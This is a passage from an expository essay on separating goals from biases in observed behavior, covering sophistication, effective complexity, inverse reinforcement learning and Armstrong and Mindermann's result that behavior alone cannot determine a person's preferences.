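Epstein concludes that separating a string into model and noise requires substantial limits on both the models and their codes. He compares a class that reaches K(x) quickly for every string to a theory that no observation could contradict. Markov chains, which predict each symbol from the last few, can fail to reach K(x). Some short programs generate sequences in which all blocks of a given length appear equally often in the long run, and Markov chains cannot compress these sequences to anywhere near their true complexity. A driver who chose her exits from such a sequence would look random to an observer who allowed only Markov chains.

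For the driver heading for the airport, a suitable limit is to allow only sets whose descriptions include a single destination and every rule used. The model then includes the airport and the rules again, and the steps return to the third driver's curve. *Defining and Generating Compositional Structure* (2026) defines the structural information in a string relative to a chosen model class, which makes the dependence on that class explicit.

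A restricted class can also hide simple structure. Banerjee (2026), in *Orbits as Strong Models*, studies sets that arise from symmetries, where a group of transformations turns each member into the others. For one natural family of symmetries, some strings have a very simple unrestricted model, but the simplest adequate model within the family is about as complex as the string itself. Banerjee argues that any space of symmetries small enough to search will miss some simple structure. A failed search therefore shows only that the string has little structure of the permitted kind, and the string may still not be random. Similarly, Orseau and colleagues' triangle seemed to have no goal until they allowed the goal to change.

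With a suitable class, the curve ranks models by complexity and separates model from residual at each level, but it provides no way to divide the model into a goal and a planner. Two planner–reward pairs that yield the same policy, such as the two accounts of the commuter's Friday detour, determine the same set of records, or the same probabilities, and so occupy the same point on the curve. K(S) is the length of the shortest program that lists the set, and that program need not contain a reward function.

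## Sophistication and effective complexity as measures of the meaningful part

The structure function gives a curve for each record of behavior. Sophistication and effective complexity reduce the curve to one number, the length of the part of the description that states regularities. Both give coin tosses a value near zero, although the tosses have the highest possible Kolmogorov complexity. A high value means that the regularities take a long description, which does not by itself show that someone had a purpose.

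### Sophistication

Moshe Koppel introduced sophistication in the late 1980s, and Vitányi (2006), in *Meaningful Information*, develops it for finite strings. The model is a function f, and the residual is an input d for which f(d) = x. In Vitányi's example, x is a series of astronomical observations, f contains the laws of gravity, and d contains the measurement errors. For a driver, f can be a program that contains the map, the planner and the destination, and turns a list of errors into a record of turns. The sophistication of x is

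soph(x) = min K(f), over all total functions f with K(f) + ℓ(d) ≈ K(x),

where ℓ(d) is the length of the shortest input that produces x, and ≈ allows a difference of a constant number of bits. The value is the complexity of a minimal sufficient statistic, with functions in place of sets.

A function is total if its program stops with an output on every input. Without this requirement, f could be an interpreter that runs any program it receives. The same short f could then describe every x in K(x) bits plus a constant, with the shortest program for x as its input d. Vitányi shows that every record would then have a sophistication of about zero.

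An interpreter is not total, because some of the programs it runs never stop. No total program can replace it, even for running only total programs. Suppose one could run every total program when given its number. Then a program that takes a number i, runs program i on input i and adds 1 to the result would also be total, but it would differ from every total program, including itself, which is a contradiction.

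The sets used in the structure function are a special case in which f maps a position in a list to the record at that position. Vitányi proves that finite sets, probability distributions and total functions all give the same amount of structure, up to logarithmic terms. He also finds that sophistication can range from about zero to nearly the full length of the string. It is near zero for a random string, because f can copy its input, which takes almost no bits to state. But for every n there is an n-bit string whose sophistication is at least about n − log n − 2 log log n, so nearly all its information belongs to the model. Nobody can prove that a particular string has high sophistication. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) attributes this to Chaitin's incompleteness theorem, which limits what any formal system can prove about the complexity of individual strings.

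### Effective complexity

In 1996, the physicists Murray Gell-Mann and Seth Lloyd proposed effective complexity, the length of a compressed description of an object's regularities. Ay, Müller and Szkoła (2008) define it formally in *Effective Complexity and its Relation to Logical Depth*. Their model is a probability distribution E over possible records that must meet two conditions.

1. The record x is typical of E, meaning that E(x) ≥ 2^(−H(E)(1 + δ)). Here H(E) is the entropy of E, the average number of bits needed to encode a record drawn from it.
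2. The total information K(E) + H(E) is at most K(x) + Δ.

The tolerances δ and Δ are small numbers that the observer chooses. The effective complexity of x is the smallest K(E) among distributions E that meet both conditions.

Suppose E describes a driver who passes 100 junctions on the way to the airport and has a 10 percent chance of making an error at each. The entropy of E is 62.7 bits. A record with 10 errors takes exactly that many bits, so it is typical. A record with 20 errors takes 110.3 bits and is typical only if δ is at least 0.76.

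A record without any errors takes only 15.2 bits, so it meets the first condition, which excludes only records that are too improbable. Stating the airport and the error rate takes 13.7 bits, and adding the distribution's entropy brings the total information to 76.4 bits. A code that names the airport and gives the number of errors as zero describes the whole record in 13.7 bits. The distribution therefore fails the second condition unless Δ is at least 62.7, because its entropy includes the uncertainty about errors that this driver never made.

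Effective complexity uses the average residual under the model E, while sophistication uses the residual of the actual record. If E gives equal probability to every member of a set S, both residuals are log₂|S| bits.

### Four kinds of behavior

The table shows both measures for four drivers who each pass 100 junctions. It uses the restricted code from the drivers' structure functions, in which a model must include its destination and every rule, and adds four models for always taking the same exit. The length of the shortest description in this code is used in place of K(x).

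| Behavior | Whole description (bits) | Model (bits) | Residual (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same exit every time | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Random exits | 200 | 0 | 200 |
| To the airport, with 10 scattered errors | 73.5 | 13.7 | 59.8 |
| To the airport, with three habits and 4 other errors | 101.9 | 73.7 | 28.2 |

The third column gives both the sophistication and the effective complexity, which are equal here because every model is a set with equally probable members. The random driver has the highest Kolmogorov complexity, but the driver with many habits has the highest sophistication and effective complexity. In the general theory, where K allows any program, Ay and colleagues prove that an incompressible string of n bits has an effective complexity of at most about log n, roughly the number of bits needed to state the string's length.

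Combining randomness with constancy does not produce high sophistication or effective complexity either. Vereshchagin and Shen give the example of a string whose first half is random and whose second half is all zeros. The set of all strings that end this way is a simple model, and the string is typical of it. The behavior of a driver who picks exits at random for 50 junctions and then always turns left would also have low values on both measures.

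The figures for the two airport drivers depend on the restriction. If the code allows every finite set as a model, the destination and the habits can move into the residual, since ordinary behavior almost certainly has a flat structure function. Ay and colleagues find a similar limit for effective complexity. If a string's effective complexity exceeds a certain threshold, the string takes astronomically long to compute from a short description. Even intricate patterns, such as those of two mixing fluids, lose their complexity when computation is unlimited, so *From Entropy to Epiplexity* proposes a measure of structure for observers with limited computing power.

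### The slack parameter and coarse sophistication

Sophistication requires a description that is nearly the shortest, and the observer has to decide how near. With a slack of c bits,

soph_c(x) = min K(f), over all total functions f with K(f) + ℓ(d) ≤ K(x) + c.

For the driver with three habits, the sophistication falls in steps as the slack c grows. It is 73.7 bits with no slack, 53.7 once c reaches 11.6 bits, 33.7 once c reaches 32.3, and 13.7 once c reaches 68.6. When c reaches 98.1, the set of all records qualifies and the sophistication is zero.

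For some strings, sophistication drops all at once as the slack increases. *Relativity of Depth and Sophistication* (2020) describes a string x for which the only set that gives a nearly shortest description is {x} itself. Suppose that x has 10,000 bits, that its shortest program has 9,980, and that the set of all 10,000-bit strings takes almost no bits to state. With a slack of 19 bits, only {x} qualifies and the sophistication is 9,980. With one more bit of slack, the set of all strings qualifies and the sophistication is almost zero. *m-sophistication* (Bauwens, 2010) shows that a closely related measure has the same problem, since a fixed increase in slack can lower its value for some n-bit strings by about n − 2 log n bits, which is nearly the whole value.

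In 2009 Antunes and Fortnow proposed coarse sophistication, which adds the slack to the value as a penalty:

csoph(x) = min [soph_c(x) + c], over all values of c.

The 10,000-bit string now has a value of about 20 instead of 9,980 or zero. For the driver with three habits, the minimum is 53.7 + 11.6 = 65.3 bits, given by the model that includes the rules about gas stations and toll plazas but not the one about schools.

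A little algebra shows what the penalty does. A set S needs a slack of K(S) + log₂|S| − K(x), so

csoph(x) = min [2K(S) + log₂|S|] − K(x), over all sets S that contain x.

Coarse sophistication thus selects the same model as a two-part code with a weight of 1/2 on the residual. The rule about schools takes 20 bits to state and shortens the residual by 31.6 bits. With the weight of 1/2, that reduction counts as only 15.8 bits, so the selected model leaves the rule out.

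The penalty also limits the coarse sophistication of an n-bit string x to n/2 plus a logarithmic term. The set {x} gives a value of about K(x), and the set of all n-bit strings gives about n − K(x). The smaller of these is never more than n/2. A record of 100 four-way choices has 200 bits, so its coarse sophistication is at most about 100 bits.

Coarse sophistication is no easier to compute than the original measure. According to *Quantifying the Rise and Fall of Complexity in Closed Systems* (2014), even approximating sophistication requires two linked searches, one over possible models and one over ways to specify the data x given each model. Bauwens proves that no procedure whose estimates only rise, or only fall, can approximate coarse sophistication, even to within a large error.

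### Dependence on the programming language

Changing the programming language changes K(x) by at most a constant. Bloem, de Rooij and Adriaans (2015), in *Two Problems for Sophistication*, argue that many versions of sophistication lack this stability and that it may be impossible to measure sophistication objectively.

Some versions count the bits in the first part of the shortest program for x, which specifies a model. The count depends on how the language encodes models. In the talk *The problem of Sophistication*, Bloem and colleagues describe a language that encodes model number i as 2^i zeros followed by a 1. In this language, a model that would normally take 400 bits needs more storage than the observable universe has. K(x) still rises only by a constant, because a program can specify an interpreter for a more compact language once and continue in that language.

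Measuring the model by K(f), as Vitányi does, solves this problem, since different languages then agree on the length of every model up to a constant. But even a small change in length can matter when the slack is a sharp cutoff. With a slack of 15 bits, only {x} qualifies as a model of the 10,000-bit string. In a language that needs 10 more bits to print x, K(x) is 9,990, so the set of all strings comes within the slack and the sophistication falls from 9,980 to almost zero. Bloem and colleagues show that in some languages, every model except the sets with one member has a penalty larger than the slack. The sophistication of a string then always equals its Kolmogorov complexity, and the model contains all of the string's noise.

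The opposite failure, putting too much information in the residual, can occur even with total functions. Totality rules out an unlimited interpreter but allows one that stops each program after a fixed number of steps. Bloem and colleagues set this limit with the Ackermann function, which grows so fast that the limit affects only programs with extremely long running times. Their interpreter is total, has a fixed length, and can print almost any ordinary record from that record's shortest program. In some languages, the interpreter is always the simplest model within the slack for such records. The sophistication of a driver's record would then reflect neither her destination nor her habits.

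Coarse sophistication meets part of this objection. If a new language changes no complexity by more than C bits, the formula with 2K(S) and K(x) changes by at most 3C, so its value cannot jump suddenly. The time-limited interpreter is still a problem. It has a fixed length and needs only a fixed slack, so the coarse sophistication of every ordinary record stays below a constant. A restricted code avoids this, but the value then depends on the observer's choice of code. Bloem and colleagues consider separating structure from accident unambiguously a lost cause, though they call their arguments for this general conclusion informal and say they would be happy to be proved wrong.

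### Which regularities count

In 2003 the philosopher James McAllister raised a different objection, this one to effective complexity. He argued that a data set has many regularities and that which of them are relevant depends on what the investigators want to know, so data have no unique effective complexity. For a string without any physical interpretation, he argued, the value can be near zero, equal to the Kolmogorov complexity, or arbitrary, depending on the criterion that picks out the regular part. According to *Effective Complexity* (2020), a reply to McAllister, he also concluded that Kolmogorov complexity is the better measure of information.

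Ay and colleagues' definition lets the observer restrict the permitted distributions to a set C that reflects the observer's interests. The effective complexity is then the smallest K(E) within C. They imagine a scientist who wants to explain why the fine structure constant, which sets the strength of electromagnetism, is about 1/137. This scientist accepts only theories whose expected value for the constant is close to that figure, and tends to find a higher effective complexity than colleagues who regard the value as an accident. A constraint can also express outside knowledge, such as the temperature of a gas when x records the state of its molecules.

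For the driver with three habits, suppose the observer sets Δ at 70 bits. The simplest permitted model is "to the airport, with 40 errors", which takes 13.7 bits. She turned left at 20 gas stations where another exit was quicker, but the expected number of such turns under this model is only about 2.7. An observer who considers those turns important can require a model to predict roughly the observed number. The simplest remaining model includes the gas-station rule, and the effective complexity rises to 33.7 bits. Adding a constraint can never lower the effective complexity, because it only removes models.

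Under this answer, observers with different interests still get different values, as McAllister says. Observers who state their constraints can at least see why their values differ, and those with the same constraints, tolerances and language get the same value. But the definition doesn't determine whether the gas-station turns are important. An observer who wants to know where the driver is going may reasonably ignore them, while someone who wants to predict her next turn should not.

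### Why a high value need not indicate a goal

A model may be long because it contains an elaborate goal, an elaborate set of biases, or a complicated environment. Suppose a delivery driver visits ten of the 128 destinations in a fixed order and makes no errors. Encoding the stops takes 70 bits and encoding the number of errors takes 6.7, so the model takes 76.7 bits. The model of the driver with three habits is almost as long, at 73.7 bits, but only 7 of those bits encode a goal, while 60 encode her habits.

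If the observer has no map, the model also has to include information about the environment. Suppose a driver passes the same 100 junctions on every trip to the airport and makes errors at ten of them each time. If the model lists the usual exit at each junction, the list takes 200 bits and shortens the total description after two trips. The list would be equally long for any other destination, because it records the layout of the roads. A marble has no goal, but describing its path in the same way would also take a 200-bit list if it rolled through a maze with 100 four-way forks where built-in ramps usually sent it the same way.

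A low value does not show that a goal is absent, either. The model of a driver's behavior takes 13.7 bits if she goes straight to the airport without error, and 73.7 bits if she departs from the quickest route 40 times, mostly out of habit. Regular departures from the route raise both measures, even though they make the driver less effective at reaching her goal. MacDermott and colleagues' measure of goal-directedness, which depends on how well a goal predicts the actions, would rank the driver who makes no errors higher.

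Recent work supports treating the amount of structure separately from its organization. *Defining and Generating Compositional Structure* starts from the simplest model m_x that gives a shortest two-part description of x, and its complexity K(m_x) is a form of sophistication. If x consists of the parts a and b, the paper measures the new structure that appears when they are joined by

C = K(m_x | m_a, m_b),

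the number of bits needed to describe the model of the whole when the models of the parts are already known.

Suppose the driver with a 10 percent error rate turns left at three gas stations on Monday and three on Tuesday, although another exit would have been quicker each time. A 20-bit rule about gas stations would save only 14.3 bits on either day, so neither day's model includes it. Over both days it saves 28.5 bits, so the joint model includes it, and C is about 20 bits. If she had made five such turns each day, both daily models would already contain the rule and C would be close to zero. C would also be close to zero if Monday's model had a rule about gas stations and Tuesday's had an unrelated rule about schools. The joint model would then be longer than either daily model only because it would list both rules.

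*Defining and Generating Compositional Structure* tests this distinction by evolving strings of 128 symbols over 2,000 generations. Some runs select for a high estimate of K(m_x), and others select for new structure at every scale as short segments join into longer ones. A computable code based on replacement rules, which name repeated sequences, stands in for Kolmogorov complexity. Selecting for K(m_x) alone produces strings with more and longer rules but little nesting, whereas selecting for new structure at every scale produces fewer, shorter rules that build on one another.

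In a similar experiment with images, selecting for K(m_x) tends to produce stacks of unrelated colored bands, while selecting for new structure at every scale produces more unified designs with recurring shapes. A high K(m_x) can therefore come from many independent regularities, and a driver could raise her K(m_x) by picking up unrelated habits. The experiments do not show how much the scores would change with a different compressor.

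## Whether a systematic mistake is encoded as a preference or as an error

A habit lengthens the model of a driver's behavior whether it is part of her goal or her planner. Suppose that each of her ten errors on the way to the airport was an exit toward a bakery, and that she took such an exit at every junction with a bakery in sight. A 20-bit rule predicts all ten turns, twice the five needed to justify a rule of this length. The message then takes 7 bits for the airport, 20 for the rule and 6.7 for the number of errors, which is now zero. The total falls from 73.5 to 33.7 bits.

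The rule, like the commuter's Friday detour, can go into the reward function if she likes bakeries, or into the planner if they only distract her. The table leaves out the route-finding program, which is the same in every row.

| Account | Goal (bits) | Planner (bits) | Residual (bits) | Total (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten listed errors | 7 | 6.7 | 59.8 | 73.5 |
| She likes bakeries | 27 | 6.7 | 0 | 33.7 |
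| Bakeries distract her | 7 | 26.7 | 0 | 33.7 |

The two accounts with a bakery rule predict the same exit at all 100 junctions, but their lengths may differ by a few bits. The reward function must specify how much a bakery is worth to her, although any value that outweighs the longest detour produces the same turns. The planner must specify that the rule applies whatever goal it receives. A three-bit difference corresponds to odds of eight to one, but changing the programming language can easily reverse it.

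Small differences like this can matter a great deal to someone who wants to help her. Suppose a navigation app must choose between two equally long roads, one with ten bakeries and one with none. Each detour takes her 3 minutes, and a visit is worth 5 minutes of her time if she likes bakeries and nothing if they merely distract her. The road with bakeries then leaves her 20 minutes better off if she likes them and 30 minutes worse off if she doesn't. The app should choose that road only if the account in which she likes bakeries is more than 1.5 times as probable as the one in which they distract her, and a difference of 0.6 bits is enough for that. The figure of 5 minutes is itself an assumption, since her turns imply only that a visit is worth more than 3 minutes to her if she likes bakeries.

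### A bias that acts on many goals

A planner with the bakery rule predicts that she will also turn toward bakeries on the way to the harbor. Suppose an observer has records of m trips to m different destinations, and the rule holds on all of them. Let the rule take b bits, and let L(G) be the total length of the m destinations. Putting the rule in the planner takes

L(G) + b bits,

while repeating it in each trip's reward function takes

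L(G) + mb bits.

The planner version is shorter by (m − 1)b bits, or 80 bits for a 20-bit rule and five trips, but only if the code states each reward function separately. If reward functions can share a term, the sender can state "she likes bakeries" once and add it to every destination. Both versions then take L(G) + b bits, apart from a few bits of bookkeeping, so they are tied again.

Some biases are harder to share in this way because they take a different form for each goal. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) studies hyperbolic discounting, in which an agent multiplies the value of an outcome at delay d by 1/(1 + kd), where k sets the strength of the discounting. With k = 1 and delays in days, $110 tomorrow is worth $55 today, so the agent prefers $100 now. But $110 in 31 days is worth $3.44 today and $100 in 30 days is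 worth $3.23, so the agent plans to wait for the larger sum. When the 30th day comes, it takes the $100 instead. An agent that discounted by the same factor for every day of delay would never reverse its choice like this.

The same discounting formula can explain why a dieter stops for a donut and why a student watches television the night before an essay is due. The dieter and the student are tempted by different things, so if their reward functions can share only fixed terms, each function has to specify its own temptation and when it becomes irresistible. The table assumes that this takes b bits per goal, as many as stating the discounting formula once.

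| How the code states m goals | Bakery rule as preferences | Discounting as preferences | Either one in the planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each goal separately | mb | mb | b |
| With shared terms | b | mb | b |
| With any shared program | b + constant | b + constant | b |

In the first two rows, encoding discounting in the planner clearly gives the shorter description. In the last row, the sender can write one program that takes a goal, works out what a hyperbolic discounter with that goal would do, and rewards exactly those actions. The general result on degenerate pairs uses a closely related construction. Applying the program to all m goals adds only a constant to the description length, so the many-goals argument works only if the code limits what goals can share.

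Finding the same bias in many people doesn't settle whether it is a preference or an error either. If a thousand drivers turn toward bakeries, the sender can state once either that people like bakeries or that bakeries distract people, so the number of drivers doesn't affect which description is shorter. A thousand people with different goals who each give in to a different temptation are more informative, but only because their goals differ.

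A pattern of choices can be shorter to describe as part of the planner without being a mistake. Someone who dislikes risk may choose a sure gain over a gamble with a higher average payoff, whether the gain is money, vacation days or a faster trip home. One planner rule can cover all these choices, yet economists usually treat risk aversion as part of a person's preferences.

### The donor who may only want to seem generous

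Daniel Kokotajlo gives an example in which simplicity seems to find the right goal. A donor says she wants to help the poor, but she gives little, conspicuously, and to ineffective charities. One explanation is that she means it, with a separate reason for each exception. Another is that she wants her friends, and herself, to believe she cares about the poor. By assumption, both fit her behavior equally well, but the second is much simpler. Kokotajlo suggests that anyone who therefore concludes that she doesn't really care is using something like Occam's razor to infer her preferences. Someone who thinks the longer explanation is true would have to say that simplicity is not enough. Kokotajlo accepts that one case can't prove the general claim, but he doesn't see this one as a counterexample to simplicity.

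The result can change when the observer considers how she pursues her other goals. Suppose naming either goal takes 7 bits and each of the three exceptions takes 20. Describing her as wanting to help the poor then takes 67 bits, while describing her as wanting to seem generous takes 7. But suppose she also puts off saving for retirement, works harder when people are watching, and buys whatever product has the most moving advertisement. If the planner already contains three general rules for these habits, the same rules may explain her donations. If they do, the description in which she wants to help the poor no longer needs separate exceptions, and its 60-bit disadvantage disappears.

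An observer could also offer her a chance to donate to an effective charity without anyone else knowing. Refusing would suggest that she mainly wants to impress her friends. Accepting would be harder to interpret, since she might give in private to keep believing that she is generous.

### Inferring temptation and false beliefs from a walk

Evans and colleagues built a program that infers preferences and biases together. Its agents walk around a grid of streets with a vegetarian café, a noodle shop and two branches of a donut store. One agent, Alice, takes the shortest path toward the café but goes into a donut store on the way. The other branch was closer to where she started, so her route is inefficient whether she prefers donuts or vegetables. Her route makes sense if she is a "naive" discounter, who sets out for the café without foreseeing that she will give in to temptation near the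 donut store. Beth, a "sophisticated" discounter, foresees the temptation and takes a longer route to avoid the store.

For each walk, the program calculates how probable many combinations of preferences, beliefs, discount rates, noise levels and types of discounting are, given the agent's steps. It infers that Alice either acts very randomly or is naive. If she is naive, the café must be worth more to her than the donut store, but not by enough for her to have resisted the donuts.

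In a third example, an agent goes to the donut store twice and to the café once, the second time by Beth's long route. The program assigns a probability of 0.59 to the agent preferring the café, an advantage of only about half a bit. This probability rises if the observer considers high noise less likely from the start. A version without time-inconsistent agents infers a preference for donuts and treats the trip to the café as noise.

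Evans and colleagues then asked people to judge similar walks. In one experiment, 120 participants who had already seen the agent walk efficiently to the café twice gave their highest ratings to explanations about giving in to temptation or avoiding it. In another, 50 participants saw the three walks, which included two visits to the donut store, and 27 of them (54 percent) inferred a preference for the café. That is hard to distinguish from an even split, but it counts against the idea that people simply infer a preference for whatever an agent chooses most often.

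Temptation became a less popular explanation when the experimenters removed the earlier walks and allowed more alternatives. Alice might not know about the closer donut store, or she might like the farther one better. Both the program and the 31 people who wrote explanations for her walk favored these accounts over temptation. Temptation explains her walk only if the values of the café and the donuts fall within a narrow range, and specifying such values takes more bits. The preferred explanation depended partly on whether the reward function could give the two donut stores different values.

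More recent work adds other biases to the planner. Zhu, Katt and Kaski (2025), in *More Than Irrational*, model people who act optimally on beliefs distorted by a limited memory. They argue that, within this family of models, an observer can infer both the memory limit and the beliefs from behavior alone, and they test the approach in a navigation task with memory decay. Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning*, estimate which objects an agent attends to and find that this differs systematically from standard inverse reinforcement learning. They apply the method to artificial agents in driving scenarios taken from real roads. An observer could use it to ask whether the driver notices bakeries more than road signs. Like the program of Evans and colleagues, both methods start with a particular kind of bias built into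 the planner.

### Why noise models misread repeated mistakes

Many methods for inferring rewards account for random noise but not for biases. Evans and colleagues mention someone who smokes every day while wishing to quit. Suppose a Boltzmann-rational model with β = 1 allows two possibilities, that smoking is one unit better for him than abstaining or one unit worse. Encoding a day on which he smokes takes 0.45 bits if smoking is better and 1.89 bits if it is worse. After 30 days, the difference is 43 bits, so under this model the data favor the conclusion that he likes smoking by about ten trillion to one. The model treats each day as independent evidence, although one addiction could explain all 30.

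If the planner includes a 20-bit rule for the addiction, each day of smoking no longer needs extra bits. Describing him as wanting to quit then takes 20 bits more than describing him as liking to smoke, however many days he smokes. Other actions can change this difference. If he throws away his cigarettes or pays for a course to help him stop, these actions have to be encoded as errors under a reward function for smoking alone. Beth's long walk around the donut store is evidence of the same kind.

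Laidlaw and Dragan (2022), in *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution*, propose a general way to capture repeated errors without naming each bias. In their example, a man can walk to work by three routes. Route B is the best, but he takes route A four days in a row. If the reward is known and fixed, an ordinary Boltzmann model still predicts route B on the fifth day, because it treats each day's choice as independent of the others. Laidlaw and Dragan instead apply the Boltzmann rule to whole policies:

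P(π) ∝ exp(βJ(π)),

where J(π) is the total reward that policy π can expect. A policy links what he does on different days, so each walk provides information about the next.

Code length can depend heavily on whether the days are treated as independent. Suppose the Boltzmann probability of route A is 20 percent. If the days are independent, recording five walks along it takes 5 × 2.32, or 11.6 bits. In the extreme case where each possible policy always follows a single route, the first walk takes 2.32 bits and the other four take none. Real people are less consistent, so the actual method allows policies that vary from day to day and updates its predictions more gradually.

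Laidlaw and Dragan tested the method on recordings of people playing Overcooked, a video game in which two players cook and deliver soup together. In all three kitchen layouts, the ordinary Boltzmann model predicted people's actions no better than random guessing. The distribution over policies predicted them nearly as well as a model trained on many recordings of other players, although it had to adapt to each person within a game of less than three minutes.

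These predictions assume that the reward is known, so every recurring departure from the best policy goes into the planner. If the observer doesn't know what the man on route A wants, four walks along it could equally mean he prefers the view. Laidlaw and Dragan expect better predictions to lead to better reward inference, but leave that step to future work.

Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, keep the Boltzmann model but change β from one judgment to the next. They work on reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a language model using a reward function fitted to people's choices between pairs of answers. A second language model estimates the probability D that a choice reflects a cognitive bias, and the method sets

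β = 1 / (1 + exp(−k(θ − D))).

Here θ is the threshold at which the method begins to discount a choice heavily, and k sets how abruptly it does so. With θ = 0.5 and k = 10, a choice with D = 0.1 gets a β of 0.98, and one with D = 0.9 gets 0.02. If the two answers differ by two units of reward, the first choice provides 2.8 bits of evidence about which is better, and the second provides 0.05.

Horter and colleagues report that models trained in this way choose biased answers less often, even when three-quarters of the training choices are biased. Their test questions have correct answers. One describes Linda, who cares about social justice, and asks whether she is more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement. Many people choose the second, although it can't be more probable than the first. Probability theory settles that question, but no comparable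 rule determines whether a driver ought to like bakeries.

Mistakes that disappear with practice are easier to separate from preferences. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi et al., 2026) studies an observer who tries to infer the reward of an agent that is still learning to act well. The paper proves guarantees for some methods and shows that no such guarantee is possible in other settings. If the driver stops visiting bakeries once she learns how much time the visits take, they were probably mistakes. If she continues, she may like bakeries or may never overcome the distraction.

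Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, argues that unlimited data would not remove the difficulty. He imagines an observer with unlimited computing power and a complete table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations. The observer must still find a reasonable approximation to what the person wants. Christiano calls this the "easy goal inference problem" and considers it wide open. The table already predicts the person's behavior perfectly, so greater accuracy can't improve the model. Perfect prediction lets a machine imitate the person, but to do better than the person, it needs a model of which parts of the behavior are errors. Christiano therefore considers the model of errors "the main affair."

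He accepts that simple error models work in narrow settings, such as driving from one place to another, but doubts that they are adequate for designing a city or running a company. He also thinks describing how people depart from their goals is probably no easier than describing their behavior completely. His observer, like Armstrong and Mindermann's, has no unexplained behavior left to account for.

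### Prices that depend on an irrelevant number

Bakeries could plausibly be either a taste or a distraction. An experiment on pricing seems at first to offer a clearer case of error. In *Coherent Arbitrariness* (2003), Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec report showing 55 business students six products, including wine, chocolates and a cordless keyboard. The students first said whether they would buy each product at a price in dollars equal to the last two digits of their social security number. They then said the most they would pay for it, knowing that their answers could lead to a real purchase.

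Students with numbers above the median offered between 57 and 107 percent more than the others, depending on the product. The fifth of students with the highest numbers offered an average of $56 for the keyboard, while the fifth with the lowest offered $16. Yet more than 95 percent valued the keyboard more than a cordless trackball and the better wine more than the ordinary one. Ariely and colleagues call this combination coherent arbitrariness, because the relative prices are orderly but their overall level depends on an irrelevant number.

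*Tom Sawyer and the construction of value*, a later paper by the same researchers, points out that social security numbers are effectively random, so students with high and low numbers should have the same underlying tastes on average. This rules out the possibility that one group simply liked wine more. Ruling it out requires knowing how the numbers were assigned, which a record of prices alone could not show.

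A code can still describe the result as a preference. One planner rule, that people's offers move toward a number they have just considered, covers all six products, but one shared preference for paying amounts close to such a number covers them too. The second description need not be longer than the first. Almost everyone would call it absurd because they believe that a social security number is irrelevant to the value of wine.

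Armstrong and Mindermann use this effect, which psychologists call anchoring, to argue that a reasonable account of human biases must be complex. They note that such an account must also specify how strong the bias is and explain, for example, why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. Which product shows the stronger effect depends on the measure. The correlation between the digits and the offers was 0.42 for chocolate and 0.33 for both wines, but students whose digits were in the top fifth offered 2.2 times as much as those in the bottom fifth for chocolate, and 3.2 times as much for either wine.

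The size of the effect is uncertain too. Maniadis, Tufano and List reported that they failed to replicate it, but Uri, Joe and Leif (2013), in *Forthcoming in the American Economic Review*, replied that the new results were consistent with the original ones. A meta-analysis of 53 studies by Maniadis and coauthors found a moderate effect, smaller than in the early studies. A weaker effect saves fewer bits per offer, so a rule for it must cover more offers before it saves more bits than it takes to state.

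Ariely and colleagues draw a conclusion that challenges the division into goal and planner itself. They suggest that a student may begin with only a range of acceptable prices, say $5 to $30 for the ordinary wine. The first decision then fixes a point in the range, and later decisions stay consistent with it. A second experiment supports this with a sound that participants heard before pricing it. After 30 seconds of the unpleasant sound, 132 people stated how much they would have to be paid to hear it again for various lengths of time. On average, they asked for 60 cents if the experimenters had first mentioned 50 cents, 40 cents if they had mentioned 10, and 44 cents if they had mentioned no price.

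If 44 cents is the true value, the other two averages are errors of +16 and −4 cents. But if people have only a range of values, there is no true value for the planner to distort. The reward function would have to contain the whole range, and the observer would have to decide whether choosing a point within it counts as a mistake.

### When an experiment can reveal a bias

Experiments can distinguish between some accounts of behavior that passive observation can't. In *From Observation to Intervention*, Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026) study a user who repeatedly chooses among several options, each of which succeeds with a fixed probability. She chooses each option with the probability she assigns to its being the best. The observer sees her choices but not their results. In the driver's case, by contrast, the observer knows the map but is uncertain about the driver's goal.

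Suppose the user overlooks half of her successes. With two options that succeed 80 and 40 percent of the time, she learns as if they succeeded 40 and 20 percent of the time. An unbiased user who starts with the same beliefs, and whose options really have those lower rates, chooses in the same way. Biechy and colleagues prove that the two users' sequences of choices have identical probabilities, however long the record is. A method based only on choices therefore can't identify the biased user more reliably than guessing.

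Making an option fail on purpose doesn't help in this case, because both users notice every failure. It does help detect confirmation bias, in which a user increasingly ignores failures as she becomes more confident that an option is good. An unbiased user eventually abandons an option after enough forced failures, while a sufficiently confident user with confirmation bias keeps choosing it. Biechy and colleagues calculate how many failures are enough for any desired error rate. It remains an open question whether passive observation alone could detect confirmation bias.

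The test assumes that the user wants successes. Someone who enjoys the option for its own sake would also keep choosing it after a long run of failures, just as a driver who likes bakeries might keep turning toward them after learning that they have all sold out of bread.

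## Why the simplest planner–reward pairs include degenerate ones

A taste for bakeries and a weakness for them are both believable accounts of the driver, but short accounts need not be believable. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that, in any language where a few basic operations take little code, the shortest accounts of a person include one in which everything she does is what she wants and another in which she wants nothing. They also prove that every account has a counterpart of about the same length with the opposite goal.

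### An observer with nothing left to learn

Armstrong and Mindermann assume an observer who already knows the environment and the person's whole policy π. Reward functions can take any values between −1 and 1. A planner–reward pair (p, R) is compatible with the policy if p(R) = π exactly, and the observer only has to choose among the compatible pairs.

A fixed policy that assigns one action to each state can still describe someone who turns left today and right tomorrow at the same fork, because a state can include everything that has happened so far. Armstrong and Mindermann note that their setting can also represent partly hidden environments and choices that look random.

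### Behavior rules out no reward function

For every policy π and every reward function R, some planner p satisfies p(R) = π (Armstrong and Mindermann's first theorem). The proof is to choose the planner that returns π for every reward function. Complete knowledge of the commuter's turns therefore can't determine whether she wants to be early, to be late, or to turn left only on prime-numbered dates.

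Behavior rules out some planners. A planner that always returns "turn left" can't account for a commuter who sometimes turns right. But any planner that can return π does so for some reward function.

The same problem appears in Bayesian terms. If the observer considers planners and reward functions independently, the probability of the policy given a reward function is

P(π|R) = Σ P(π|R, p) P(p), summing over all planners p.

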